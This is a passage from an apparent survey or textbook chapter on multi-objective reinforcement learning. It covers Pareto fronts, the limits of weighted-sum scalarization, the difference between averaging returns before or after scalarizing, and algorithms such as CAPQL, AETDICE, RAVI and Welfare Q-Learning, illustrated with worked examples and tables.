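| a | a | (6.5, 8) |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) |

As p and q vary between 0 and 1, the average returns fill the parallelogram with these four corners. None of the deterministic policies dominates another, but the last one, at (10, 2.5), lies below the line segment between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). It is dominated by a random policy that takes a always in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 0, which has average returns of (11, 3.5).

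The Pareto front consists of two edges, from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and from there to (12.5, 2). Along each edge the agent randomizes in only one state, which is typical. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the front lies on the surface of a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Except in coincidental cases, neighbouring corners differ in a single state. Their search method therefore solves one weighted problem to find a first corner, compares that policy with those that differ from it in one state, and follows the edges until it has covered the front.

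Luo and Pappas prove similar results for long-run averages. They also show that with K objectives, a nonlinear function that increases with every objective can be maximized by mixing at most K deterministic policies. In one of their examples, a sensor must save energy while keeping a distant receiver informed. The corners of the front are threshold policies, and a policy on an edge between two corners chooses at random in only one state, so a nonlinear function may require little randomness.

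However, some randomized policies can be improved. An agent that tosses a fair coin in both states earns (8.25, 5.25), although (8.25, 6.25) is available. Lu and colleagues use this policy to show a difference from the single-reward case, where changing the action in one state can always improve a policy that isn't yet optimal. Here, changing only p or only q raises one objective and lowers the other. Setting p = 0.6 and q = 1 raises both objectives, giving (8.9, 5.6). Their other proof of convexity generalizes this by showing that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, changing it in several states at once can move its return in any direction.

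### Which policies are enough

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by the scalarization function, by whether the user accepts stochastic policies, and by whether the agent must find one policy or a set to choose from later. Their classification, adapted in this table, assumes SER because they apply the function to average returns.

| Scalarization function | Policies the user accepts | One policy, for a known function | A set of policies, for a function not yet known |
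|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Deterministic or random | One deterministic stationary policy | Deterministic stationary policies, with an optimal one for every choice of weights |
| Nonlinear | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy, possibly history-dependent | The Pareto front of all deterministic policies, including history-dependent ones |
| Nonlinear | Random ones too | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | The same set as for a linear function, plus mixtures of its members |

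The last row is surprising because an algorithm can compute the corners using weighted sums alone and leave the mixing for later, even if the user's function is nonlinear. Roijers and colleagues point out that the full Pareto front, the usual goal of multi-objective methods, is necessary only when the user wants a set of policies, the function may be nonlinear, and every policy has to be deterministic.

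Only neighbouring corners should be mixed. In the two-state example, an equal mixture of (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2), which are not neighbours, gives (8.25, 5.25), the same poor result as the fair coins.

### Corners and ties

By the theorem, every undominated average return is optimal for some weights, but a designer may not be able to obtain that return by choosing weights. In the two-state example, let w be the weight on the first objective. The best policy earns (4, 8.5) if w is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) if w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) if w is above 1/2. Every other point on the front is optimal only when w is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and then it has the same score as every other point on its edge.

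Suppose the user wants the two returns to be equal. The best such policy has p = 0.875 and q = 1 and earns (7.25, 7.25). With equal weights it scores 7.25, but so do (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and every point on the line between them, so a learning algorithm may settle on any of these. A weight of 0.49 on the first return gives (6.5, 8), and a weight of 0.51 gives (12.5, 2). The solution still jumps suddenly, as it did in Deep Sea Treasure, even though this front has no concave region.

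Lu and colleagues state that almost all weights select a corner, and that the exact weights for an edge are useless in practice because a tiny error in them leads back to a corner. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which excludes nearly all of the front. Li and colleagues make a similar point about methods that sample many weights and collect the results.

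The Chebyshev function can separate the tied points. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a weighted sum on a single choice between actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, the weighted sum scores every mixture of the two at 0.5, and with any other weights it selects one of the pure actions. The Chebyshev function, with (0.8, 0.8) as its reference point, has different weights for each mixture, selecting (0.5, 0.5) at equal weights and (0.4, 0.6) at weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the Chebyshev function gives users better control, even where weighted sums can in theory reach every Pareto optimal policy.

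Weighted sums can find the candidate policies, as the table shows, but they can't choose among them if the user wants balance. A mixture's weighted score is never higher than its best component's, so a user who strictly prefers the mixture to every component must have a nonlinear preference. In the taxi example, Nash welfare applied to the average return is highest when the taxi stays in A or drives to B with equal probability. The average return is then (1.5, 1), with a product of 1.5, compared with 1.44 for the perfectly even (1.2, 1.2) and 0 for each pure policy.

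### A bonus for randomness

Lu and colleagues propose to remove the ties by changing the reward. Their algorithm, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds the same bonus to every objective:

R(s, a) + αH(π(s))

H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state. It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. α sets the size of the bonus. Entropy is strongly concave, which makes the flat edges of the front curve outwards. A sliding line then touches the front at only one point, so each choice of positive weights has a single best return, and a small change in the weights changes that return only slightly.

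In the two-state example with α = 0.5, the probability of taking a in state 0 becomes 1/(1 + e^(16w − 8)). As w rises from 0.49 to 0.51, this probability falls from 0.54 to 0.46, whereas without the bonus it would drop from 1 to 0. A designer who wants equal returns can set w to about 0.387 and get roughly (7.18, 7.19).

That is slightly below the (7.25, 7.25) available without the bonus, because the bonus also makes the agent take b about 7% of the time in state 1, where a is better. With α = 0.1, a weight of about 0.476 gives almost exactly (7.25, 7.25). But changing the weight by 0.01 then shifts each objective by roughly half a point, compared with about an eighth of a point at α = 0.5. Lu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, with a larger bonus making learning more stable but moving further from the original problem.

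The experiments tested CAPQL on four simulated robots: a hopper, a walker, a half-cheetah and a humanoid. The rewards covered forward movement and low control effort, and for some robots also staying upright or avoiding hard contacts. One network took the weights as an input and had to perform well for all of them. Over five training runs per robot, CAPQL scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods on all four and learned faster. Its results also varied far less between runs than those of the one competitor that used continuous actions. On the hopper, larger values of α made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance began to fall.

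These results are good evidence that CAPQL learns well, but not much evidence about whether it fills in the edges of the front. The score was the weighted return at ten randomly drawn sets of weights. Every set of weights has an optimal corner, so a method that found only the corners could get a perfect score. The weights also stayed within 22.5 degrees of equal, so neither weight fell below about 0.29 for the two-objective half-cheetah. Some of the gain may be unrelated to ties, since CAPQL extends soft actor-critic, a single-reward method that already uses an entropy bonus.

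The two-state environment gives better evidence on coverage. There, the version without a bonus fluctuated between corners and sometimes mistakenly placed its estimates between them. With α = 0.5, the learned returns matched the target almost perfectly and covered the whole front of the modified problem.

### When mixing is not an option

Some users cannot accept a random policy, for example when choosing a patient's therapy, and for them the original argument against weighted sums still applies. A policy with memory may help, as in White's problem, but only if the agent can alternate between policies within a run. The submarine's run ends at the first treasure, so it would have to switch policies from one run to the next.

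The two cases are easy to combine wrongly. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) plans how many redundant components a system should have and how to maintain them. It accepts only deterministic stationary policies but ignores any that a random policy would dominate, so the planner can use a weighted sum and solve an ordinary linear program. In the taxi example, the same rule would discard (1, 1) because of a mixture the operator isn't allowed to use, and only the two lopsided policies would remain.

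Convexity can also fail because the agent cannot represent every random policy. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) chose weighted sums in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* because of Lu and colleagues' theorem. They trained one network to generate a robot controller for any given set of weights. Of the three methods compared on seven simulated tasks, theirs had the highest hypervolume on four and the lowest only on the half-cheetah. On that task, many different sets of weights led to nearly the same behaviour, but two similar sets led to clearly different behaviour.

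Shu and colleagues explain that weighted sums cannot find solutions on flat or concave regions of the front. Solutions on a flat region tie under the same weights. Concave regions should not exist if every stationary policy is available, but they probably reappeared because the available controllers were limited. Each controller draws its actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak and so cannot represent a random choice between two very different movements. The network that generates the controllers also produces only a small family of them. A user could still achieve the missing trade-offs on average by training two controllers and picking one at random at the start of each run.

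Even then, the improvement is only in the average. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Vamplew's group describe a mixture with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 that beats a deterministic policy on both objectives, but they warn that many users may prefer the deterministic policy's more consistent results. The taxi's operator might well agree, because under the mixture that averages (1.2, 1.2), one of the two neighbourhoods gets no rides on any given shift.

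## One welfare function, two criteria: averaging before or after scalarizing

The taxi's mixture leaves one neighbourhood without rides on each shift. ESR accounts for this because it averages the scores of individual runs, whereas SER scores only the average return. The two criteria can therefore favour opposite policies for the same scalarization function, as Kim and colleagues show in *AETDICE* with an example small enough to solve by hand.

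An agent takes one forced step that earns nothing and then chooses among three actions, which end the run with total returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The scalarization function is Nash welfare in its logarithmic form, log x₁ + log x₂. If the agent takes the actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average return is:

(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃, p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃)

The two components sum to 10 − 2p₂, which is at most 10. Two positive numbers with a sum of at most 10 have a product of at most 25, with equality only when both are 5. The best policy under SER is therefore an even mix of the two lopsided actions, with a score of log 25.

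Under ESR the three actions score log 9, log 16 and log 9. A random policy scores the average of these, so randomizing cannot beat the best single action. The agent should take the balanced action every time, for a score of log 16.

A weighted sum with weight w on the first objective gives the three actions scores of 1 + 8w, 4 and 9 − 8w. One of the two lopsided actions always scores at least 5, so the balanced action is not optimal for any weights.

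| Policy | Average return | Weighted sum, equal weights | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | 5 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Second action | (4, 4) | 4 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | 5 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Even mix of first and third | (5, 5) | 5 | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

The even mix is the best policy in the table under SER and ties for the worst under ESR. The balanced action lies below the line joining the other two, so a user who accepts random policies can ignore it if they care about averages, but not if they care about individual runs.

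### The weights hidden in a welfare function

With equal weights, the even mix gets the highest weighted score in the table, although it shares that score with both lopsided actions. This holds more generally. Let v* be the achievable average return with the highest score u(v*), and suppose that the achievable average returns form a convex set and that u is differentiable at v*. For any other achievable return v, the agent can also move a small fraction ε of the way from v* towards v. Its score is then approximately:

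u(v*) + ε∇u(v*)·(v − v*)

Here ∇u(v*) is the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each objective at v*. Since no achievable return scores higher than v*, the second term cannot be positive, so:

∇u(v*)·v ≤ ∇u(v*)·v*

The SER optimum is therefore also optimal for a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient of the welfare function at that point. For Nash welfare the gradient is (1/x₁, 1/x₂), which is (0.2, 0.2) at (5, 5). The taxi's best average return under Nash welfare was (1.5, 1), where the gradient is (2/3, 1). Rescaled to sum to 1, the taxi's weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the same weights at which its two lopsided outcomes tied at 1.2.

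When the optimum is a mixture of policies with different average returns, it ties with its components under these weights, as on the edges of the front in the two-state example. In the two-step problem, an agent that takes the first action with probability p and the third otherwise has a weighted score of 5 for every p, but the product of its average returns, (1 + 8p)(9 − 8p), is 9 at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches 25 at p = 1/2. If the second action earned (6, 6) instead, it would be the SER optimum by itself, and equal weights would select it without a tie.

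The result fails without convexity. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, the SER optimum is (4, 4), where the gradient again gives equal weights, but either lopsided action scores higher under those weights. Differentiability matters less. The minimum has no gradient at (5, 5), but because it is concave, (5, 5) is still optimal under some set of weights. Concavity also gives a converse. If an achievable return is optimal under the weights given by the gradient of u at that return, it maximizes u over the achievable returns, because a concave function never rises above its tangent plane.

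None of this lets a designer skip the nonlinear problem, since the weights depend on the optimum. AETDICE, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, learns both together. It keeps one multiplier per objective, which acts as a weight on that objective's rewards and equals the gradient at the solution. It also penalizes policies for departing from its training data, and this penalty breaks the tie, much as the entropy bonus did in CAPQL. (A later section covers algorithms for SER.)

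### One run or many

The right criterion depends on whether the same people receive the returns from every run. If the same two people receive them every day, a day of (9, 1) followed by a day of (1, 9) leaves them with (10, 10), which is better for both than the (8, 8) from two balanced days. If a different pair receives the returns each day, the person who received 1 gains nothing from the 9 that someone else receives the next day.

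Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, also illustrates SER with a commuter who wants a low average travel time over months. But a commuter who cares only about average time has a linear preference, so the two criteria agree. The order of averaging and scalarizing matters if, for example, the commuter has monthly limits on both time and money and nothing depends on any single trip.

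The order of averaging and scalarizing can matter even with a single objective. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that can continue its usual operations or put most of its workforce into risky exploration. The company pays a penalty if it delivers less than its contracts require. Suppose each unit sells for 1, the contracts require 10 units and the penalty is 5. The usual operations yield exactly 10 units, while exploration yields 0 or 24 with equal probability.

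Exploration yields 12 units on average, which would satisfy the contract, so under SER it scores 12 and ranks above the usual operations, which score 10. But the company would breach the contract half the time. ESR includes the penalty in those runs, so exploration scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 24 = 9.5 and ranks below the usual operations. If the customers check every delivery, SER gives the wrong answer.

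Researchers in robust optimization, which looks for decisions that hold up under uncertainty, face the same choice. In *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) give the same advice about when to summarize outcomes first and when to scalarize first. One of their examples scores outcomes by distance from a target. With a target of (5, 5), the even mix's average outcome matches the target exactly because its errors cancel, but each individual run is 5.7 away. The balanced action is always 1.4 away.

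Tu and colleagues also allow summaries other than the average, and for some of these the order doesn't matter. If a user judges a policy by its worst case and combines objectives by taking the minimum, both steps take a minimum. The even mix then scores 1 and the balanced action scores 4 in either order, so the user doesn't have to choose between the two criteria.

Averaging first has a practical advantage, according to Tu and colleagues, because it leaves an ordinary multi-objective problem that is easy to explain. An analyst can show a committee the average travel time and pollution of each transport plan before anyone has agreed on a scalarization function. Under ESR, the committee would have to see the whole distribution of outcomes or agree on a function first, because the averages are not enough to compare the plans.

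### How many runs count as many?

Many real uses lie between a single run and an unlimited number. Suppose a policy will run N times and the user applies u to the average of those N return vectors:

E[u((R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N)]

This is ESR when N = 1 and approaches SER as N grows. The table for the two-step problem converts each score from a logarithm back to a product, so the balanced action always scores 16.

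| Number of runs | Even mix | Balanced action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 16 |
| 100 | 24.8 | 16 |
| No limit | 25 | 16 |

With two runs, the mix repeats the same lopsided action half the time, for a product of 9, and otherwise takes one of each, for a product of 25. The average of log 9 and log 25 is log 15, just below log 16. With three runs, the chance of repeating the same action every time falls to one in four. The other cases split two to one and give a product of 23.2, which raises the average above log 16, so three runs are enough to put the mix ahead in this problem.

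That number depends on how the designer writes Nash welfare. Over two runs, the mix averages 17 under the plain product, already beating the balanced action's 16, but under the geometric mean the two tie at 4. The three forms are interchangeable only under SER, so the choice between them matters whenever N is finite.

The comparison also assumes that the agent follows one of these two policies and has no memory of earlier runs. Without memory, an agent can do slightly better at N = 2 by taking the balanced action 84% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time, which scores 16.04. An agent with memory can do much better by taking the first action in one run and the third in the other, which gives an average of (5, 5) and a product of 25. With memory, the balanced action is best only when there is a single run.

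*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies the same gap in a broader setting. In convex reinforcement learning, the objective is a nonlinear function of the visitation frequencies. It can reward exploration, risk aversion or similarity to an expert. Researchers usually apply this function to the expected frequencies, which amounts to assuming an infinite number of runs. Mutti and colleagues point out that a trading strategy is used only once in the real world, and that engineers often judge a robot trained in simulation on a single real run.

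They prove a limit on how much a designer can lose by optimizing for infinitely many runs when there will be only n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most:

4LT√(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

T is the number of steps in a run, S is the number of states, and L limits how sharply the objective can change with the frequencies. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. It is very conservative. For 6 steps, 3 states, L = 1 and 95% confidence, 100 runs give a bound of 14.6, although an objective with L = 1 cannot vary by more than 2. The bound becomes informative only after about 5,300 runs, whereas in the two-step problem the better policy changed with three runs.

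Mutti and colleagues also computed the best policies for three tiny environments in which only one run counts. In the first, the agent should divide six steps as evenly as possible among three states. The policy that is optimal for infinitely many runs chooses at random in every state, so it sometimes visits one state too often. The best single-run policy is deterministic, depends on the states already visited, and divides the steps evenly every time. In the second, the agent should copy an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. Over 12 steps, the single-run policy matches the expert's proportions exactly, while the infinite-run policy often doesn't. In the third, a risk-averse investment problem, the single-run policy also performed significantly better.

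One run is the most favourable case for their argument, and they chose the environments for simplicity, so we can't infer from these results how large the loss usually is. The results do show that the infinite-run assumption can fail in quite ordinary tasks. However, avoiding the assumption takes a lot of computation. The exact method of Mutti and colleagues treats every possible history as a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

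### A layer inside the average and a layer outside

Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in a single formula, which they call the Aggregation–Expectation–Transformation (AET) framework:

G(E[F(R)])

F converts each run's return vector into one or more utilities, and G combines the averages of those utilities. If F leaves the returns unchanged and G is concave, the formula is SER. If F is nonlinear and G is a weighted sum, it is ESR. If both are linear, it reduces to the ordinary weighted sum. In the new case, both are nonlinear.

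One family in the framework interpolates between ESR and SER. It uses the function u_a(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), which is linear at a = 0 and becomes the logarithm at a = 1. Kim and colleagues apply it with a = 1 − α inside the average and a = α outside, and call the result the balanced scalarized return. At α = 0 the inner function is logarithmic and the outer one is linear, which gives ESR. At α = 1 the two are swapped, which gives SER.

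In the two-step problem, the inner function gives an average utility on each objective of (4^α − 1)/α for the balanced action and (9^α − 1)/(2α) for the even mix. These are equal at α = 0.5, since 9^0.5 + 1 = 2 × 4^0.5 = 4. The balanced action is best when α is below 0.5, and the mix is best when α is above it.

In larger problems, the transition from ESR to SER behavior can be more gradual. Kim and colleagues trained agents on Fair-Taxi, where a taxi serves two groups of passengers, and observed 100 runs of each agent. The ESR agent consistently served both groups within a run, while the SER agent served only one, chosen at random. As α increased, one-group runs gradually replaced the balanced ones. In a maze with three goal regions, SER had higher average returns than ESR but varied much more between runs, and an intermediate α fell between them on both measures.

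Some preferences require one nonlinear function inside the average and another outside it. Suppose the second action in the two-step problem earned a balanced (5, 5), and the user wanted every run to concentrate on one objective but both objectives to do equally well over time. SER with Nash welfare gives the even mix and the balanced action the same score, because both average (5, 5). An ESR objective that squares each return and adds the squares scores the balanced action lower (50 against 82), but it gives the same score to mixing evenly and always favouring the same objective. Squaring the returns before averaging and applying the logarithm afterwards makes only the even mix optimal, with average utilities of (41, 41) against (25, 25) for the balanced action and (81, 1) for the first action.

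Kim and colleagues tested a preference of this kind on a simulated four-legged robot, with movement in two perpendicular directions as the objectives. The inner function, exp(x/50), rewards going far in one direction, and an outer sum of logarithms rewards balance between the directions. The trained robot moved in only one direction on each run, but used both directions across runs. It scored 13.69 on the combined objective, compared with 13.05 for a weighted-sum method with equal weights, 13.04 for an SER method and 12.23 for an ESR method. Because the scores are sums of two logarithms, the 0.64 lead over the weighted sum corresponds to a geometric mean about 38% higher. A weighted sum of the inner utilities could in principle support the same behaviour, but by the gradient argument the desired mixture would only tie with its components.

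### When a best policy exists

A finite problem with a single additive reward always has an optimal policy. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) examined which scalarization functions preserve this guarantee under SER. They proved that continuity is enough if the policy only has to be optimal from a given starting state. The achievable average returns of a finite problem form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches its maximum on such a set. The optimal policy can be stationary, though it may have to be random.

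A function that increases with every objective but has a jump offers no such guarantee. Rodriguez-Soto's 2026 paper gives the example of one choice between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the function:

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus 1 if x > 0

The user cares mainly about the second objective but doesn't want the agent to neglect the first completely. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its SER is 2 − p/2 for any positive p, but only 1 when p = 0. Reducing p raises the SER until p reaches zero, so the SER can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it. This example improves on the 2024 paper's function, 1/|x − y|, which counts as increasing only because no achievable outcome in that problem dominates another.

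The trouble comes from the strict inequality. If the user gave the bonus for x of at least 0.1, then p = 0.1 would be optimal, so designers who want thresholds can usually have them. Switching to ESR would also help, because it scores each run separately. A run that ends at (1, 0) scores 1.5 and one that ends at (0, 1) scores 1, so the agent should always take the first action. More generally, a problem with finitely many states, actions and possible rewards and a fixed number of steps has finitely many histories. The construction of Mutti and colleagues then turns ESR into an ordinary finite MDP, which has an optimal policy for any scalarization function.

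Rodriguez-Soto explains why these results do not contradict the theorem of Lu and colleagues that every undominated average return is optimal for some weights. An increasing function may have no best policy, but if it has one, that policy is on the Pareto front, where weighted sums can support it.

With a single additive reward, one policy can be optimal from every state, but such a policy is harder to find when u is nonlinear. Rodriguez-Soto proves that one exists when u is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential. For other functions, even smooth and strictly increasing ones, there may be no such policy. Under SER, a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum does, but under ESR it can change the ranking because it is applied to each run separately.

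The two-step problem shows why if the forced first step earns (2, 0) instead of nothing. From the start, the best policy under SER takes the first action with probability 3/8 and the third with probability 5/8, for an average total of (6, 6). An agent that reconsidered this plan at the second state and counted only future rewards would switch to the even mix, which is still the best policy for those rewards alone. Under ESR, the best action changes from the second to the third, because the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27.

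## Sharing rewards among several users: why the best action depends on the past

A forced reward of (2, 0) at the start of the two-step problem changed the best action under ESR, even though the later options stayed the same. Peng and colleagues use a simpler example to show why the ordinary Bellman equation cannot handle this dependence on past rewards. An agent's goal is to maximize the product of two objectives. In its current state it can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0). Taken alone, these score 1 and 0, so the first is better. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), which score 11 and 100, so it should choose the second.

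The cause is visible when we multiply out the product for a past of (a, b) and a future of (x, y):

(a + x)(b + y) = ab + bx + ay + xy

The agent can ignore ab because it is the same for every future, but it must account for bx and ay, which weight future rewards by past ones. For example, past rewards of (0, 10) add a weight of 10 to the first objective. A weighted sum has no such cross terms, so its ranking of futures never depends on the past. The ordinary Bellman equation gives each state one value, so the agent chooses the same action in that state whatever rewards it has already collected.

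The recursive method of Tang and colleagues doesn't remove this difficulty. An agent can compute a return vector one reward at a time, which is enough to evaluate a fixed policy. But to choose the best action from the current state alone, it also needs a ranking of futures that stays the same when the same past rewards are added to each. Ranking futures by the product of the users' returns doesn't have this property.

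If an agent wants to maximize the largest reward in a single stream and nothing is random, it can ignore past rewards when choosing an action, because an earlier reward can make two futures tie but cannot reverse their order. When outcomes are random, an earlier reward can reverse the order. Suppose the agent wants a high expected maximum and can choose between a certain reward of 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 7. With no earlier reward, the certain reward is better, because the gamble's expected maximum is 3.5. If the agent has already received a 5, the gamble is better, because it raises the expected maximum to 6, while the certain reward leaves the maximum at 5.

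### What an agent without memory can lose

Fan and colleagues show that ignoring the past can lose almost all of the achievable Nash welfare. In their example, one of n users, chosen uniformly at random, first receives a point. The agent then reaches the same state whoever received it, and must choose one user to leave out while all the others get a point. If it leaves out the user who already has a point, everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise, the user left out ends with 0, so Nash welfare is 0.

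A stationary policy leaves out user i with some fixed probability pᵢ. Its expected Nash welfare is:

p₁/n + p₂/n + … + pₙ/n = 1/n

An agent that remembers who received the first point scores 1 every time. With ten users, a stationary policy can score at most 0.1, even if it randomizes its actions.

This loss does not show up in SER. If the agent leaves out each user with equal probability, a user receives an average of 1/n of a point from the first step and 1 − 1/n from the second, for a total of 1. The stationary policy's SER is therefore also 1, the best possible. This agrees with the earlier result that random stationary policies can match the average return of any policy with memory.

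### Putting the past into the state

The agent does not have to remember everything. If two histories end in the same state with the same accumulated reward and the same time left, they offer the same possible totals. The agent can therefore treat those three items together as one enlarged state. Let V(s, C, t) be the highest expected score from state s, with accumulated reward C and t steps left. When no time is left, the total is known:

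V(s, C, 0) = u(C)

Before that, the agent chooses the action with the best average over the possible next states:

V(s, C, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, C + γᵀ⁻ᵗR(s, a), t − 1)

The sum runs over the next states s′. T is the length of the whole run, so T − t steps have passed and the next reward is discounted by γᵀ⁻ᵗ. The scalarization function is applied only at the end, when the return vector is complete. Peng and colleagues prove by induction on t that this extended Bellman equation gives the best possible ESR.

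In the taxi example, the taxi following the equation gives a ride in A when three intervals remain. It is then still in A, with rewards of (1, 0) and two intervals left. Driving to B leaves time for one ride there, which raises the product to 1, whereas more rides in A would keep it at 0. The best action in A therefore changes during the run.

The best action depends on the time left as well as on the accumulated reward. Suppose the taxi is in A and has collected (1, 0) but has four intervals left. It should give another ride in A, then drive to B and give two rides, for a total of (2, 2) and a product of 4. Driving to B immediately yields at most (1, 3), with a product of 3.

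*Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (Peng, Pauwels and Baier, 2025) describes the same fix as a change of reward. In the enlarged state space, the agent receives a scalar reward, which is zero until the last step and then equals u applied to the agent's total. Without discounting, a designer could instead reward each step with the increase in score, u(C + r) − u(C), because these increases add up to the final score minus a constant.

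Either way, the result is an ordinary MDP, so under ESR some deterministic policy on the enlarged state is optimal, although following it may require memory.

### How much the larger state costs

Accumulated reward is much more compact than a full history. If each of two objectives gives a reward of 0 or 1 per step for 100 steps, there are at most 101², or 10,201, possible vectors of accumulated reward, while an agent with two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences. But the number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and five objectives allow about 10.5 billion.

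Fan and colleagues prove that some such difficulty is unavoidable for Nash welfare when the number of users can grow. Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible goods, into a decision process:

1. Put the goods in any order and make each one a state.
2. In each state, let the agent choose which user receives the good.
3. Reward that user with the value they place on the good, and give everyone else 0.
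4. Move to the next good, and end the run after the last.

A run's return vector lists the total value each user received, so a good policy also produces a good division of the goods. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that approximating the best Nash welfare within some constant factor is NP-hard for indivisible goods. Finding a policy that comes this close to the best Nash welfare is therefore also NP-hard, even when the environment is deterministic and fully known to the agent.

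An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss the best division. Suppose two users agree that five goods are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the agent hands them out in that order. If each choice maximizes the product of the users' totals so far, the agent gives the first two goods to different users and ends with totals of 7 and 5, for a product of 35. Giving both 3s to one user and the rest to the other yields 6 each, for the best possible product of 36. The agent rules out this division at the second good, because giving both 3s to one user leaves the product at 0, while splitting them raises it to 9.

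SER is much easier to optimize here if the agent may randomize. Giving a good to each user with probability 1/2 has the same average effect as cutting it in half, so the goods can be treated as divisible. Fan and colleagues note that an algorithm can efficiently compute the best randomized policy for SER.

For ESR with a small, fixed number of objectives, Peng and colleagues propose an approximation called Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI). Discounting can produce infinitely many accumulated reward vectors, so RAVI rounds each component down to a multiple of a step size α and solves the extended Bellman equation on the resulting grid. The number of grid points grows as (T/α)ᵈ, where d is the number of objectives.

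The guarantee requires a smooth scalarization function. If changing the total by less than δ changes the score by less than ε, then a step size of α = δ/(Td) gives a policy within ε of the best score. This can require a very fine grid. For d = 2 objectives, T = 10 time steps, an error of ε = 0.1 and a score of ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), the paper's choice of δ gives α = 0.0025, which results in 4,000 levels per objective and 16 million accumulated vectors. The calculations within each time step can run in parallel, and a graphics processor ran them about 560 times faster than an ordinary processor.

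The hardness proof and the approximation are compatible because RAVI's running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The exact problem is NP-hard even with two users, since with equal valuations it includes the classic problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. RAVI avoids this obstacle by rounding, so its solutions are only approximate.

### Welfare Q-Learning

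Fan and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the larger state. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, and each entry is a vector of estimated future rewards. After c steps, the agent chooses the action that maximizes u(C + γᶜQ(s, a)), where C is the reward accumulated so far. This solves the n-user problem, because the agent's choice depends on which users already have a point.

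The learning update, however, does not use the accumulated reward. After a move to state s′, the algorithm updates its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the best score based on future rewards alone. The table therefore estimates future rewards for an agent that chooses actions without considering the rewards it has already received.

This can mislead the agent one step earlier. Suppose it can either end the run with (4, 4), or collect (0, 10) and move to the state where it chooses between (1, 1) and (10, 0). Without discounting, the table values the second route at (0, 10) + (1, 1) = (1, 11), whose product is 11. The agent therefore takes (4, 4), whose product is 16. If it had taken the second route, it would have correctly chosen (10, 0) in the next state, for a total of (10, 10) and a product of 100.

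Welfare Q-Learning still did well in both of Fan and colleagues' simulations. In the first, a taxi carried one passenger at a time between several pairs of places, and each pair counted as a separate objective. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Weighted sums had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because they favoured the easiest journeys. A stationary policy based on the same learned table did worse than Welfare Q-Learning on both measures. Switching between the best policies for each pair came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but only after a search found a good switching interval of 227 steps.

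In the second simulation, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared and disappeared at random. Welfare Q-Learning again had the highest Nash welfare. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords when all three resources had equal values, but gathered swords and ignored gems when the experimenters raised the value of a sword from 10 to 50. The Nash agent kept roughly the same balance throughout.

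Peng and colleagues later compared the algorithm with RAVI in a taxi environment, using runs of 100 steps and a coarse step size of α = 1. The table gives average Nash welfare. The switching method divides the time equally between the best policies for each passenger group.

| Passenger groups | RAVI | Switching, with a known environment | Welfare Q-Learning | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
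| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

Welfare Q-Learning performed worse than simple switching with two or three groups and better with four or five. RAVI performed best throughout, but it had the advantage of a model of the environment.

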